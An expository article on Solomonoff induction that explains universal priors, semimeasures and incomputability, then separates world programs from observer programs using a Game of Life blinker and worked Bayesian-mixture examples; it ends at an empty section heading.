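# Solomonoff induction and the difference between a world model and the observations it predicts

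## The basic machinery of sequences, programs and weights

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published in 1964. It starts from a string of data and considers every computable hypothesis about how the string might continue. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, then revises the weights as data arrive, using Bayes' rule from probability theory. The result is a probability for each possible next symbol. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so people use it as a standard for judging methods that computers can carry out. It interests philosophers because it seems to answer the old question of what justifies expecting a pattern to continue.

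### The task

The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* recounts a 1956 discussion in which Solomonoff proposed to the computer scientist John McCarthy the problem of predicting the rest of a sequence from its beginning. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that printed the beginning and then kept printing would supply a reasonable continuation. The discussion got stuck there because many machines print the same beginning but continue it differently, and McCarthy's suggestion gives no way to choose among them.

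Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated all induction as the extrapolation of one very long string of symbols. In the usual modern form of the task, given by Sterkenburg (2026) in *Solomonoff Induction*, the symbols are bits, 0 or 1, that arrive one at a time. A predictor is a rule that takes any finite string of bits and returns the probability that the next bit is 0 and the probability that it is 1. When the actual bit arrives, it is added to the string, and the predictor is applied to the longer string. The string of bits received so far is called the observation sequence, or x.

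Many problems can be written as sequence prediction, since bits can encode any alphabet. Sorting pictures into kinds, for example, becomes predicting the last label in a sequence where each picture is followed by its label. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that inductive problems can generally be rewritten this way. They add that only the predictions matter to someone who has to make decisions, not the models behind them. This choice makes prediction the goal of the method and any model of the world a means to it.

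### The machine and its programs

A hypothesis in this theory is a computer program, so the theory needs a fixed computer to run it on. It uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, with three tapes. The input tape holds the program, which the machine reads from left to right. The work tape serves as scratch paper, where the machine can move both ways, write and erase. The machine writes its results bit by bit on the output tape. Theorists call such a machine monotone, meaning that further input may lengthen the output but cannot change what is already written. A program can go on printing forever, which suits a stream of data with no fixed end.

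Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate every other. The input to a universal machine is a description of the machine to imitate, followed by the input for that machine. But the tape holds only zeros and ones, so no separator marks where the description ends. Lang explains the standard remedy in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. It is to put the length of the description in front of it, and the length of that length in front of both.

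The description 10110 has five bits, and five in binary is 101, which has three digits. The code therefore starts with three ones and a zero, followed by 101 and then the description, which gives the twelve bits 1110 101 10110. The machine counts three ones before the first zero, so it reads the next three bits as the length, five, and the five bits after that as the description. The overhead is small relative to a long description. A description of 1,000 bits takes 1,021 bits under this scheme, compared with 2,002 under a cruder one that Zvonkin and Levin use to separate two words in *The Complexity of Finite Objects*.

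Each complete code of this kind fixes its own end, so none is the beginning of another. Theorists call a set of such codes prefix-free. Besides marking boundaries, this property limits the total weight of all programs. The theory will give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, and these weights can act as probabilities only if they add up to no more than one. If every string counted as a program, the total would be infinite, because there are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^−n, so every length would contribute 1. Among all infinite sequences of coin flips, a fraction 2^−ℓ begin with a given program of ℓ bits. If no program is the beginning of another, no sequence can begin with two different programs, so these fractions add up to at most one. This result is called Kraft's inequality.

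The number of bits in a program is its description length. The length of the shortest program that prints a given string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea independently of Solomonoff. Both quantities depend on the machine, but one universal machine can imitate another by using a translating program, so changing machines lengthens shortest descriptions by at most a constant, the length of the translator. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, expects that constant to be modest for reasonable machines. Sterkenburg is less comfortable with it. The constant is relatively small for very long strings, but for a particular string, someone who picks the two machines afterwards can make the difference as large as they like.

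### The weight of a string

Now the central definition. For any string x,

M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. "Minimal" means that p prints x, possibly with more after it, and that no shorter beginning of p already does so. Suppose the four bits 0110 are enough to make the machine print x. Then 01100 and 01101 also print it, because the machine cannot take output back. Neither is minimal, and adding their weights of 1/32 each would count the 1/16 that belongs to 0110 a second time.

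Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x when fair coin flips fill the input tape. If coin flips produced the data directly, every string of n bits would have probability 2^−n, and the next bit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before. A string of a million ones would then have probability 2^−1,000,000. But if a 50-bit program prints ones for ever, M gives that string a probability of at least 2^−50. Regular strings have short programs, and random flips produce short programs far more often than long ones.

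Prediction then needs only the ordinary rule for conditional probability. After the observation sequence x, the probability that the next bit is b is

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x),

where xb is x with b added at the end. Programs that fail to print x drop out. The fraction compares the weight of those that print x and then b with the weight of all those that print x. These probabilities for the next bit make up the predictive distribution, and by applying the rule repeatedly one gets probabilities for longer continuations too.

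The million ones also show why M learns. The 50-bit program keeps M above 2^−50 however many ones have come in. Each further one can only lower M or leave it unchanged, and because M can't fall below 2^−50, the proportion by which it falls must shrink toward zero. So the ratio M(xb)/M(x), with b equal to 1, approaches one. Hutter gives a bound for every computable sequence. The probability that M does not assign to the correct next bit, summed over all time, is at most 0.69 times the length of the shortest program for the sequence. For the 50-bit program, the bound is about 35.

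A sum over programs with fixed outputs can still represent chance, because a program can instruct the machine to copy the rest of the input tape onto the output tape. The remaining coin flips then become the data, and the program amounts to the hypothesis of a fair coin. More elaborate programs turn the flips into rolls of loaded dice or noisy measurements. A hypothesis is therefore a program that assigns probabilities to observation sequences, including probability 1 when the outcome is certain, and M is a weighted mixture of all such hypotheses.

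### What Levin made rigorous

Solomonoff wrote in his paper's abstract that "few rigorous results are presented." He offered four models of induction and left open whether the first was equivalent to the other three. Sterkenburg reports that one of his proposals averaged over all computable probability distributions. Solomonoff noted that no computer could compute this average.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970. His results appear in the survey he wrote with Alexander Zvonkin. The class of computable distributions has no universal member, meaning one that gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. Levin therefore widened the class in two ways. He admitted distributions whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, even if it cannot compute how close the approximations are, and he allowed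 the total probability to be less than one.

The wider class does have a universal member, M. For any distribution Q in the class, there is a constant C such that C times the probability M assigns to a string is at least the probability Q assigns to it, for every string. The constant exists because random coin flips fed to the universal machine begin with the code for Q's machine a fixed fraction of the time, and the output then follows Q. Zvonkin and Levin interpreted such a distribution as what people mean by "a priori probability", the probability of data when they know nothing about its source.

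The objects in Levin's wider class are semimeasures. A semimeasure ν assigns to each finite string a number between 0 and 1 such that

- ν(empty string) ≤ 1, and
- ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every string x.

An ordinary probability measure satisfies both conditions with equality. M does not, because some programs print x and then never print another bit, though they may go on computing. These programs add to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1). Suppose the programs that print 0 after x have a total weight of 1/8, those that print 1 have 1/16, and those that print nothing more have 1/16. Then M(x) is 1/4, and the predictive probabilities are 1/2 for a 0 and 1/4 for a 1, which add up to 1/4 less than 1. Writers disagree over whether this gap means anything, such as an end to the data. Sterkenburg regards it mainly as a formal requirement for having a universal member at all. The programs that print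 nothing more can't simply be removed beforehand, because no general procedure can tell which programs will print another bit.

### Why no computer can run it

The same difficulty makes M incomputable. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^−ℓ whenever another minimal program has printed x. But it cannot determine at any stage how much weight is still to come from programs that have not yet printed x.

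The predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. As the computation runs, the estimates of M(xb) and M(x) both rise, so their ratio may rise and then fall. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approach the ratio steadily from below. If one existed, a computer could print 1s until the procedure gave another 1 a probability above one half, then print a 0 and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would predict it wrongly infinitely often, which contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence.

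The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction, that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, a computer can produce a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never converges on this sequence. The argument fails for M only because M is incomputable, so a computer cannot run it to find out which bit would defeat it.

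In 2009, Solomonoff wrote in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that incomputability does not hinder practical prediction at all. Hutter calls M a gold standard and counts ordinary data compressors among its crude approximations. Sterkenburg objects that anyone who uses an approximation has to decide when to stop refining it. If they use a computable rule to decide, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. He seems to be right that M's guarantee does not carry over to any approximation. An approximation may still predict well on the data people actually encounter, but showing this requires evidence about the approximation itself, which no theorem about M provides.

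### Sequence, forecast and world

The three tapes help to distinguish a program's output, any world it computes, and the predictive distribution, which discussions of Solomonoff induction often conflate. The output tape holds a string, and a program remains under consideration only if that string begins with the observation sequence received so far. The work tape may hold a world. For example, a program that predicts the water level in a harbour could compute the motions of the Earth and the Moon there, in three dimensions, and print only the height of the water. Another program could print the same heights from a stored table without computing a world. The definition of M depends only on each program's length and output, so it neither requires a world nor rules one out. The predictive distribution is not on any of the tapes. It comes from comparing the weights of all the programs that have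 printed x, and it assigns probability to many continuations, although only one will occur.

Careful writers also conflate the data, the forecast and the world. Lang treats the output as an encoding of the universe's history through most of his introduction, and only points out in the questions at the end that nobody observes the whole history. A hypothesis must then reproduce one observer's data, so it contains a description of the universe and a location inside it. Conflating all three leads to the mistaken conclusion that the forecast and the world must each be a single line of symbols because the data arrive as one.

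## Writing a hypothesis as a world program and an observer program

A hypothesis that describes a universe and a location inside it can consist of two programs, one for each. Hutter (2010) takes this approach in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, where he considers what physicists should want from a theory of everything, meaning a theory that covers all that happens in the universe. A world program, q, generates a universe, and an observer program, s, reads a sequence of observations out of it.

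He added the second program because a theory can contain our universe and still predict nothing. His extreme case is the string made by writing the counting numbers in binary: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in it, including any digital record of our universe, and a very short program prints it. But nobody can use it to predict anything without knowing where in the string to look.

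### Five ingredients and a camera

Hutter lists five things that a complete theory has to specify:

- the initial conditions, such as the state of the universe at the big bang;
- the evolution, meaning the laws that turn each state into the next;
- the localisation of the observer;
- the random noise, if the laws leave some events to chance;
- the observer's powers of perception.

The initial conditions and the evolution go into q. The localisation and the powers of perception go into s. Noise can enter through either program, so it is easier to leave it out at first. Without noise, the construction takes two lines:

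UTM(q) = u

UTM(s, u) = o

UTM stands for universal Turing machine. In the first line, the machine runs q and outputs u, a string that encodes the whole history of a universe. This string is like the data file of a very sharp three-dimensional film running from the big bang to the end of time. In the second line, the machine runs s with u as an extra input and outputs the observation sequence o.

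To avoid arguments about how to model a human being, Hutter uses a video camera as the observer. The camera may be fixed in one place on Earth or mounted on a robot, and it records part of u as a string of bits. Only what the camera records counts as observed, so nobody observes an electron in this sense. The camera films the dial of an instrument, and physicists infer the electron from the picture. At this stage Hutter acknowledges only one philosophical presupposition, that people can decide without controversy whether two finite strings of bits are the same.

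For such a camera, s has to specify where and when it films, which way the lens points, and how light becomes bits. It also has to specify the order of the bits, since a two-dimensional picture has to become a one-dimensional observation sequence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Solomonoff induction: Intro Dialogue* describes a robot whose webcam delivers 1,920 by 1,080 pixels of 32 bits each, sixty times a second. Each frame is about 66 million bits, and a second of film is about four billion.

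An observer program s can carry out any computation to get from the universe u to the data. Hutter compares two models of the planets, using the astronomical tables available in 1600 as the data. A model with the Earth at the centre yields the tables more or less directly, so s can be simple. If q puts the Sun at the centre, s has to convert every position into the direction in which an astronomer on the moving Earth would see the planet. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, warns against the misconception that s merely cuts a piece out of u.

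Leuenberger also disagrees with Hutter about what the data are. Hutter suggests that for a human being, the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves could replace the camera's file. But damage to the visual cortex changes a person's experience even though the signals from their eyes stay the same, so Leuenberger has s extract the state of the whole brain. The formalism can't settle this disagreement because it takes the observation sequence as given. For a predictor in Solomonoff's sense, the observation sequence is whatever string the predictor receives. If the string is meant to capture a person's experience, s also needs a rule that links physical states to experiences, which some writers call a bridge hypothesis.

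The universe string u is usually infinite, so the machine can't finish q before it starts s. Hutter has it switch between the two programs. It runs s until s needs a bit of u that q has not yet written, then runs q until that bit appears, and returns to s. If q never writes the bit, the observation sequence is undefined from there on, and the pair can't account for any data that extend past that point.

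We can also turn the pair into a single ordinary program p for Solomonoff's machine. p starts with a short routine that does the switching, followed by q and then s, each in a code that marks its own end. It takes no extra input and prints o. Its length is the combined length of q and s plus a small overhead, so the bits that locate the observer count against a hypothesis just as much as the bits that specify the laws.

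### Many dimensions on one tape

Our universe appears to have three dimensions of space and one of time, while a tape is a single line of squares. Alan Turing faced a smaller version of this problem when he introduced his machines in 1936. In the text reprinted in *Turing on Computability*, he observes that people doing elementary arithmetic sometimes use both dimensions of the page but never have to, and he concludes that a machine needs only a tape.

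A finite grid can be written on the tape row by row. In a grid with five columns, the cell in row r and column c goes to position 5(r − 1) + c. Cells that are side by side in a row stay adjacent on the tape, while a cell and the one below it end up five places apart. To find the eight neighbours of an interior cell, a program looks one, four, five and six places away in each direction. Positions 15 and 16 are adjacent on the tape but lie on opposite edges of the grid, so the program must not treat them as neighbours. The rule that determines which positions affect which preserves the grid's two-dimensional structure. The machine may take many steps to move between neighbours, but running time doesn't affect a program's weight.

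A grid that changes over time has time as an additional dimension. If the grid is finite, the program can write out the whole grid at the first moment, then the whole grid at the second, and so on forever. It cannot write out the first cell's entire history before moving to the second cell, because the first cell's history never ends.

A table that is infinite in both directions can't be listed row by row or column by column, because the listing would never get past the first row or column. Hutter considers such a table when he describes a multiverse that contains every computable universe. Each row holds the bits of the universe that one program generates. He reads the table along its diagonals, back and forth, starting with the first entry of row one, then the first of row two and the second of row one, then the third of row one, the second of row two and the first of row three. This order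 reaches every entry after finitely many steps. The hundredth entry of the hundredth row, for example, is within the first 19,900 symbols. A short calculation converts a row and column into a position and back, so an observer program can pick any one universe out of the mixture.

Hutter argues that starting with a machine that has a two-dimensional tape gains nothing. The list of all programs for such a machine would generate a list of tables, which has three dimensions and would have to be flattened to fit the tape's two.

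The diagonal method extends to any finite number of dimensions. It turns a pair of whole numbers into one whole number, so it can combine a row and a column, then combine the result with a third coordinate, and so on. Hutter uses a numbering of this kind for continuous space and time. He imagines tiny balls moving in four-dimensional space-time and considers only the points whose four coordinates are all fractions. A fraction is a pair of whole numbers, so eight whole numbers specify each point, and all the points can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bit i of the string u is 1 if a ball occupies point number i, and 0 otherwise.

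The string fixes the position and extent of every ball exactly, even though space-time contains far more points than the list does. Points with fractional coordinates lie arbitrarily close to every other point, so a ball of any size contains infinitely many of them. A particle with no extent, however, could sit at a point that is not on the list and leave no trace in the string. Hutter says the idea works for every space that occurs in established physical theories. That gives each such universe a string, but only a universe with computable laws and initial conditions has a program that prints its string.

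### The blinker world

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, makes a convenient small world. It is a grid of square cells, each live or dead, that updates in steps called generations. A cell away from the edge has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

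The grid has five rows and five columns, and everything beyond its edge counts as dead. The pair (3,2) means the cell in row three and column two. In generation 0, the live cells are (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4), which form a horizontal bar in the middle.

We find generation 1 by counting the live neighbours of each cell. The middle cell (3,3) has two, so it stays live. The cells at the ends of the bar, (3,2) and (3,4), have one each and die. The cells above and below the middle, (2,3) and (4,3), each touch all three live cells, so they become live. No other dead cell has more than two live neighbours, so the rest stay dead. The horizontal bar is now vertical, and in generation 2 it becomes horizontal again, by the same count with rows and columns exchanged. Players call this pattern a blinker.

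```
even generations      odd generations

   0 0 0 0 0             0 0 0 0 0
   0 0 0 0 0             0 0 1 0 0
   0 1 1 1 0             0 0 1 0 0
   0 0 0 0 0             0 0 1 0 0
   0 0 0 0 0             0 0 0 0 0
```

The world program q writes the 25 bits of the starting grid, row by row. It then applies the rules to them, writes the 25 bits of the next generation, and repeats. The string u therefore begins

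00000 00000 01110 00000 00000 00000 00100 00100 00100 00000

with spaces added to show the rows. The bit for the cell in row r and column c at generation t stands at position 25t + 5(r − 1) + c.

The observer is a sensor that reports 1 when one fixed cell is live and 0 when it is dead. For a sensor on (3,2), the observer program s starts at position 12, prints the bit there, moves on 25 places and repeats. It prints 1, then 0, then 1 again. The sensor exists only as the instructions in s, so it appears nowhere in the grid and doesn't disturb it.

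This example has four of Hutter's five ingredients and does not yet include the fifth, noise. The three live cells are the initial conditions, and Conway's rules are the evolution. The number 12 gives the localisation, and the choice to print one bit per generation, with 1 for live, describes the perception.

Leaving q as it is and moving the sensor gives other sequences.

| Sensor on | Positions in u | Observation sequence | Number of cells that give it |
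|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 13, 38, 63, 88, … | 1111… | 1 |
| (3,2) | 12, 37, 62, 87, … | 1010… | 2 |
| (2,3) | 8, 33, 58, 83, … | 0101… | 2 |
| (1,1) | 1, 26, 51, 76, … | 0000… | 20 |

A single world gives four different observation sequences, depending on where the sensor is. Someone who receives only zeros lives in the same world, with the same laws and history, as someone who receives 1010…. None of the four sequences alone shows that the grid has 25 cells, or even that there is a grid.

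### Letting chance in

With noise, both programs compute probabilities. Hutter writes Q(u) for the probability that the universe has the history u, and S(o|u) for the probability that the observer receives o in that universe. The probability of the observation sequence o is then

P(o) = Σ S(o|u) Q(u),

where the sum runs over all possible histories u. If Q gives probability 1 to a single history and S gives probability 1 to a single reading of it, the formula reduces to the case without noise. In a world with endlessly many random events every complete history may have probability zero, and the sum then has to run over finite stretches of history instead.

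The blinker world shows how the two kinds of chance combine. Suppose the bar is equally likely to start horizontal or vertical, and a sensor on (3,2) misreports the cell one time in ten, with each error independent of the others. The uncertainty about the bar belongs to Q, and the errors belong to S.

If the bar starts horizontal, the cell is live and then dead. The sensor reports 10 if it is right twice, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the bar starts vertical, the cell is dead and then live, so the sensor reports 10 only if it is wrong twice, which has probability 0.01. Therefore

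P(10) = ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41.

The same arithmetic gives 0.41 for 01, and 0.09 each for 11 and 00. The first bit is 1 with probability 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.5. After a first 1, the probability of a 0 is 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. If the 0 comes, the probability of another 1 is about 0.89. As long as the reports keep alternating, these probabilities climb toward 0.9 because it becomes clearer how the bar started, but they can't exceed 0.9 because the sensor keeps making errors.

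Someone who knows only P can't tell which part of the uncertainty came from the world. A different world program could include a faulty lamp that is wired to the cell and is wrong one time in ten, with an observer program that reads the lamp perfectly. This moves the errors from the observer into the world without changing any of the probabilities.

### The same sequence without the grid

The sequence 1010… doesn't need a grid at all. This program prints it too:

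1. Set b to 1.
2. Print b.
3. Replace b with 1 − b and go back to step 2.

The program stores one bit and flips it. It has no cells, neighbours or sensor. Its output will always match the reading from cell (3,2), so no further data could help distinguish the two programs. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to every observation sequence, as these do.

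The world above gave four sequences, and many other worlds also yield 1010…. The grid could have a hundred rows and include a square of four live cells far from the blinker, since Conway's rules leave such a square unchanged forever. The sensor could sit on (3,4) instead of (3,2), or on (2,3) if it started one generation later. The world could also be a lamp that someone switches on and off. Any number of worlds could lie behind this sequence, or none.

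Whether a program contains a world is sometimes a matter of interpretation. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a computer scientist asks in what sense a program that assigns probabilities to sequences is a way the world could be. One example in the dialogue is a barrel with ten white and ten green balls. Someone who has drawn M white and N green balls from it should expect the next one to be white with probability (10 − M)/(20 − M − N). A program can compute this probability by simulating the barrel, the balls and a hand that takes them out, or by counting the balls drawn of each colour and evaluating the formula. A reader who knows about barrels could find one even in the formula, because 10 − M is the number of white balls left. The theory's defender says that no sharp border separates rules for predicting a world from rules by which a world behaves. The computer scientist objects that this confuses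 the map with the territory, and the defender retreats to the weaker claim that each good way of predicting corresponds to worlds in which it would work well.

That seems right as far as prediction goes. The counting program and the simulated barrel give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from those probabilities whether there are balls. To find out which world a program describes, we have to look at how it works, and we may still have to interpret what we find.

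### Where to cut the program

The division of a program into q and s is likewise made by the analyst. M depends only on each program's length and output, so where q ends and s begins does not affect it. Another program with the same length and output gets the same weight, even if it mixes the computation of the grid with the reading of the cell so that nobody can separate them.

Even a program that divides neatly into q and s can be divided in several places. In the program for cell (3,2), q could generate the whole grid and s could pick one cell out of 25. Alternatively, q could compute the other rows internally but output only the middle row, and s could pick one cell out of five. Or q could also select the cell and print 1010…, leaving s to copy it. Hutter uses this last arrangement when he treats the binary digits of π as a universe that its observer sees in full.

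The observer program s can also contain all the data. If s may move the sensor, it can read any sequence from the blinker world by pointing at (3,3) for each 1 and at the corner for each 0. For example, the instruction "middle, middle, corner, corner, middle, corner" produces the string 110010. The world supplies only a 1 and a 0 to point at.

The multiverse of all computable universes gives a less contrived example. Hutter shows that any pair (q, s) has an equivalent pair based on that multiverse. The new world program runs every program and interleaves the results. The new observer program contains q, which it uses to extract the universe that q generates, and then reads that universe as s did. The laws of physics thus move from the world program to the observer program, but the output is the same, and the new pair is longer than the original only by a constant.

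At the end of his paper, Hutter says that the construction separates objective knowledge, in q, from subjective knowledge, in s. He adds that one might even try to argue that if the shortest pair that fits the data has a non-trivial q, this is evidence for an objective reality. But the shortest pair is a poor guide to where the boundary between q and s lies. One can always move the whole computation into q or into s by adding a constant number of bits. That constant depends on the choice of universal machine, so a different machine could make a different division the shortest. The total length depends much less on the machine than the division does.

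Leuenberger also relies on this division. He defines the probability of a sequence of mental states as Solomonoff does, as a sum over whole programs. He then says that the shortest program for the mental state of a person who really lived consists of a short program for the physical history of the universe and a program that extracts the person from it. This is plausible, since a brain assembled at random would take an enormous number of bits to describe, and the laws of physics seem to take few. But it is a conjecture, because the definition doesn't imply that the shortest program has this form. Leuenberger notes that different programs might represent the same physical events differently, and assumes for simplicity that one representation dominates.

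So a hypothesis needn't have Hutter's form, and Hutter is open about what his form takes for granted. He lists five assumptions:

1. An observer's experience consists of a single sequence of bits that grows with time.
2. An objective world exists, independent of any particular observer in it.
3. The world is computable, so some program prints its entire history.
4. The observer is a computable process within that world.
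5. The programs for the world and the observer are chosen at random.

Solomonoff's method shares the first assumption, at least as a format for the data, and considers only computable hypotheses. The fifth assumption corresponds to the coin flips on the input tape. But M doesn't require a world, so the second and fourth assumptions are additions. They specify what a hypothesis describes, and one can compute the same predictions without them.

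In *Law without law* (2017), the physicist Markus Müller does without the second assumption. He starts from the observer's state, a string of bits that encodes everything the observer remembers and currently perceives, and assumes no external world. He postulates that a version of Solomonoff's probability gives the real chance of each possible next state, whether or not the observer has any beliefs about it. From this he derives that, in the long run, it will look to observers as if they live in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws.

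Müller's later *Mind before matter* (2018) explains the result with another pattern from the Game of Life, a gun that fires small moving shapes called gliders. It treats the observer as the output part of such a computation. A glider about to hit that part will change the observer's state, so the rest of the grid helps to predict what the observer will see. The rest of the grid therefore acts as an external world, which Müller calls a "convenient fiction." In Hutter's terms, this is still a world program with an observer program reading from it. But Hutter assumes the world and locates the observer in it, while Müller starts from the observer's states and obtains the world as a good way to predict them.

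## How to weigh hypotheses and compute a prediction

Solomonoff's method computes a prediction using only the length of each program and the probability that the program assigns to the data. The calculation takes four steps.

1. Give each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its description length in bits.
2. Work out the probability that each hypothesis gave to the observation sequence received so far.
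3. Multiply each prior weight by that probability, then divide every product by the total of all the products. The results are the posterior weights, which add up to one.
4. For each possible next symbol, multiply the probability that each hypothesis gives to the symbol by the posterior weight of the hypothesis, and add up the results.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. Step 4 is a weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give each possible next symbol.

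In symbols, let w_i be the prior weight of hypothesis i, and let ν_i(x) be the probability it gives to the sequence x. The total in step 3 is

ξ(x) = Σ w_i ν_i(x),

which statisticians call a Bayesian mixture. The posterior weight of hypothesis i is w_i ν_i(x)/ξ(x), and the probability it gives to a next symbol b is ν_i(xb)/ν_i(x). When we multiply these fractions, ν_i(x) cancels, so step 4 comes to

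ξ(b | x) = Σ w_i ν_i(xb) / ξ(x) = ξ(xb)/ξ(x).

This is the same rule as M(xb)/M(x). Someone who only wants a forecast can compute ξ(xb)/ξ(x) without working out which hypothesis has the greatest posterior weight.

Rathmanner and Hutter trace the choice of prior weights to two old maxims. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, so every hypothesis starts with a weight above zero. The medieval philosopher William of Occam preferred simple theories, so shorter hypotheses start with more weight.

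### Four hypotheses and the data 1010

Suppose the observation sequence so far is 1010 and there are only four hypotheses. Their lengths are made up for illustration, since real lengths depend on the choice of universal machine.

- H1, the alternating program, prints 1010… forever and has 10 bits.
- H2, the blinker world with a sensor on cell (3,2), prints the same sequence and has 30 bits.
- H3, the fair coin, gives each bit a probability of one half and has 8 bits.
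- H4, the switching program, alternates for four bits, then prints only zeros, and has 16 bits.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of 1010 | Product | Posterior weight | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, alternating | 2^−10 | 1 | 2^−10 | 0.790 | 1 |
| H2, blinker world | 2^−30 | 1 | 2^−30 | 0.0000008 | 1 |
| H3, fair coin | 2^−8 | 1/16 | 2^−12 | 0.198 | 1/2 |
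| H4, switching | 2^−16 | 1 | 2^−16 | 0.012 | 0 |

The products are easier to compare if we multiply them all by 2^16. The alternating program then has a weight of 64, the coin 16 and the switching program 1. The blinker world has about 0.00006, which is too small to affect the first several decimal places of the prediction, so we leave it out. The total is 81. The alternating program predicts that the next bit is 1, the coin gives a 1 half the time, and the switching program predicts a 0. The weight on a 1 is therefore 64 + 8 = 72, and its probability is 72/81, or about 0.89.

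Suppose a 1 arrives. The switching program gave it probability zero and drops out. The coin's weight halves to 8, while the alternating program keeps its 64, for a new total of 72. The alternating program predicts that the next bit is a 0, which now has probability (64 + 4)/72 = 68/72, or about 0.94.

The same calculation for each stage shows how the mixture got there. The weights below are again multiplied by 2^16.

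| Data so far | Alternating | Fair coin | Switching | Probability that the alternation continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | 256 | 1 | 193/321 ≈ 0.60 |
| 1 | 64 | 128 | 1 | 129/193 ≈ 0.67 |
| 10 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 97/129 ≈ 0.75 |
| 101 | 64 | 32 | 1 | 81/97 ≈ 0.84 |
| 1010 | 64 | 16 | 1 | 72/81 ≈ 0.89 |
| 10101 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 68/72 ≈ 0.94 |

The coin program starts with four times the weight of the alternating program because it is two bits shorter. Each observed bit, whether 0 or 1, halves the coin program's weight, so the two programs have equal weight after two bits.

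If a 0 had followed 1010, the alternating program and the blinker world would have dropped out. The coin would have had 8 times the weight of the switching program, and the next bit would have been 0 with probability 5/9. The coin would have led until the fourth 0 after 1010, when the switching program would have drawn level. A hypothesis with little prior weight can therefore still end up with the most weight if the data keep favouring it, but a hypothesis whose weight falls to zero can never regain any.

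The 0.89 expresses how strongly the surviving hypotheses, taken together, support a 1 as the next bit. None of the four hypotheses gives that probability, since two give 1, one gives one half and one gives 0. The number doesn't describe a world either, so it doesn't mean that the bits come from a coin that lands on 1 in 89 per cent of flips. Such a coin would be a further hypothesis. After another 1, the coin would still be more likely to give a 1, while the mixture would give a 0 the higher probability.

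Rathmanner and Hutter make the same point with two doors, with a cat behind one and a dog behind the other. Someone is 60 per cent confident that the cat is behind the first door. Each of the two possible arrangements fixes which animal is behind that door, but the forecast probability of finding the cat there is 0.6. A mixture of deterministic hypotheses can therefore produce an uncertain forecast.

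### Probabilities from a deterministic machine

One hypothesis in the calculation above, the fair coin, assigns probabilities between 0 and 1. Each program in the definition of M either prints the data or doesn't, so the definition may look like a different method.

The fair coin's 8 bits tell the machine to copy the rest of the input tape, and they print nothing by themselves. For the machine to print 1010, the tape has to hold those 8 bits followed by 1010, which makes 12 bits in all. A 12-bit program has weight 2^−12, the same as the Bayesian result of 2^−8 times 1/16. The four extra bits contribute the factor of 1/16, which is the probability of the data in step 2.

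Sixteen 12-bit programs begin with the coin's 8 bits, and each prints a different string of four bits. The hypothesis of a fair coin is thus a set of deterministic programs, one for each way the flips could turn out. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) explains that, in general, nothing is lost by mixing only deterministic sequences, because every probabilistic hypothesis is already an average of deterministic ones.

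Plain copying produces only probabilities of one half, but a program can process the flips first. For example, a program that prints 1 if the first flip is 1, and otherwise reads a second flip and prints that, prints a 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. To get a probability of one third, a program can read the flips in pairs. It prints 1 for the pair 11 and 0 for the pairs 01 and 10, and it ignores 00 and reads another pair. The probability of a 1 is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Infinitely many inputs make this program print a 1, and M adds the weights of all of them.

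We can also do the whole example by counting. Rathmanner and Hutter derive M by treating all bit strings of some fixed length as equally likely programs and asking what fraction of them print the data. A 10-bit program has 2^20 extensions to 30 bits, and they all print the same thing if the machine never reads past the tenth bit. Among the strings of 30 bits, the numbers that print 1010 are therefore

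- 1,048,576 that begin with the alternating program;
- 1 that is the blinker world;
- 262,144 that begin with the coin's 8 bits and then 1010;
- 16,384 that begin with the switching program.

The total is 1,327,105 strings. Of these, 1,179,649 go on to print a 1: all the strings for the alternating program and the blinker world, and half of the coin's. The fraction is again about 0.89. Short programs get a higher weight in this count because they leave more space on the tape, which can be filled in more ways, so nobody has to assign that weight separately.

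The tape also shows why description length alone can't decide between hypotheses. At 8 bits, the coin is the shortest of the four, and no data can refute it because it gives every sequence some probability. Someone who always kept the shortest unrefuted hypothesis would keep the coin forever, even after a million alternating bits. But a program that uses the coin to print the data needs one more bit for each bit of data. It is as long as the alternating program after two bits of data, and longer after that.

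### The theorem that the two forms agree

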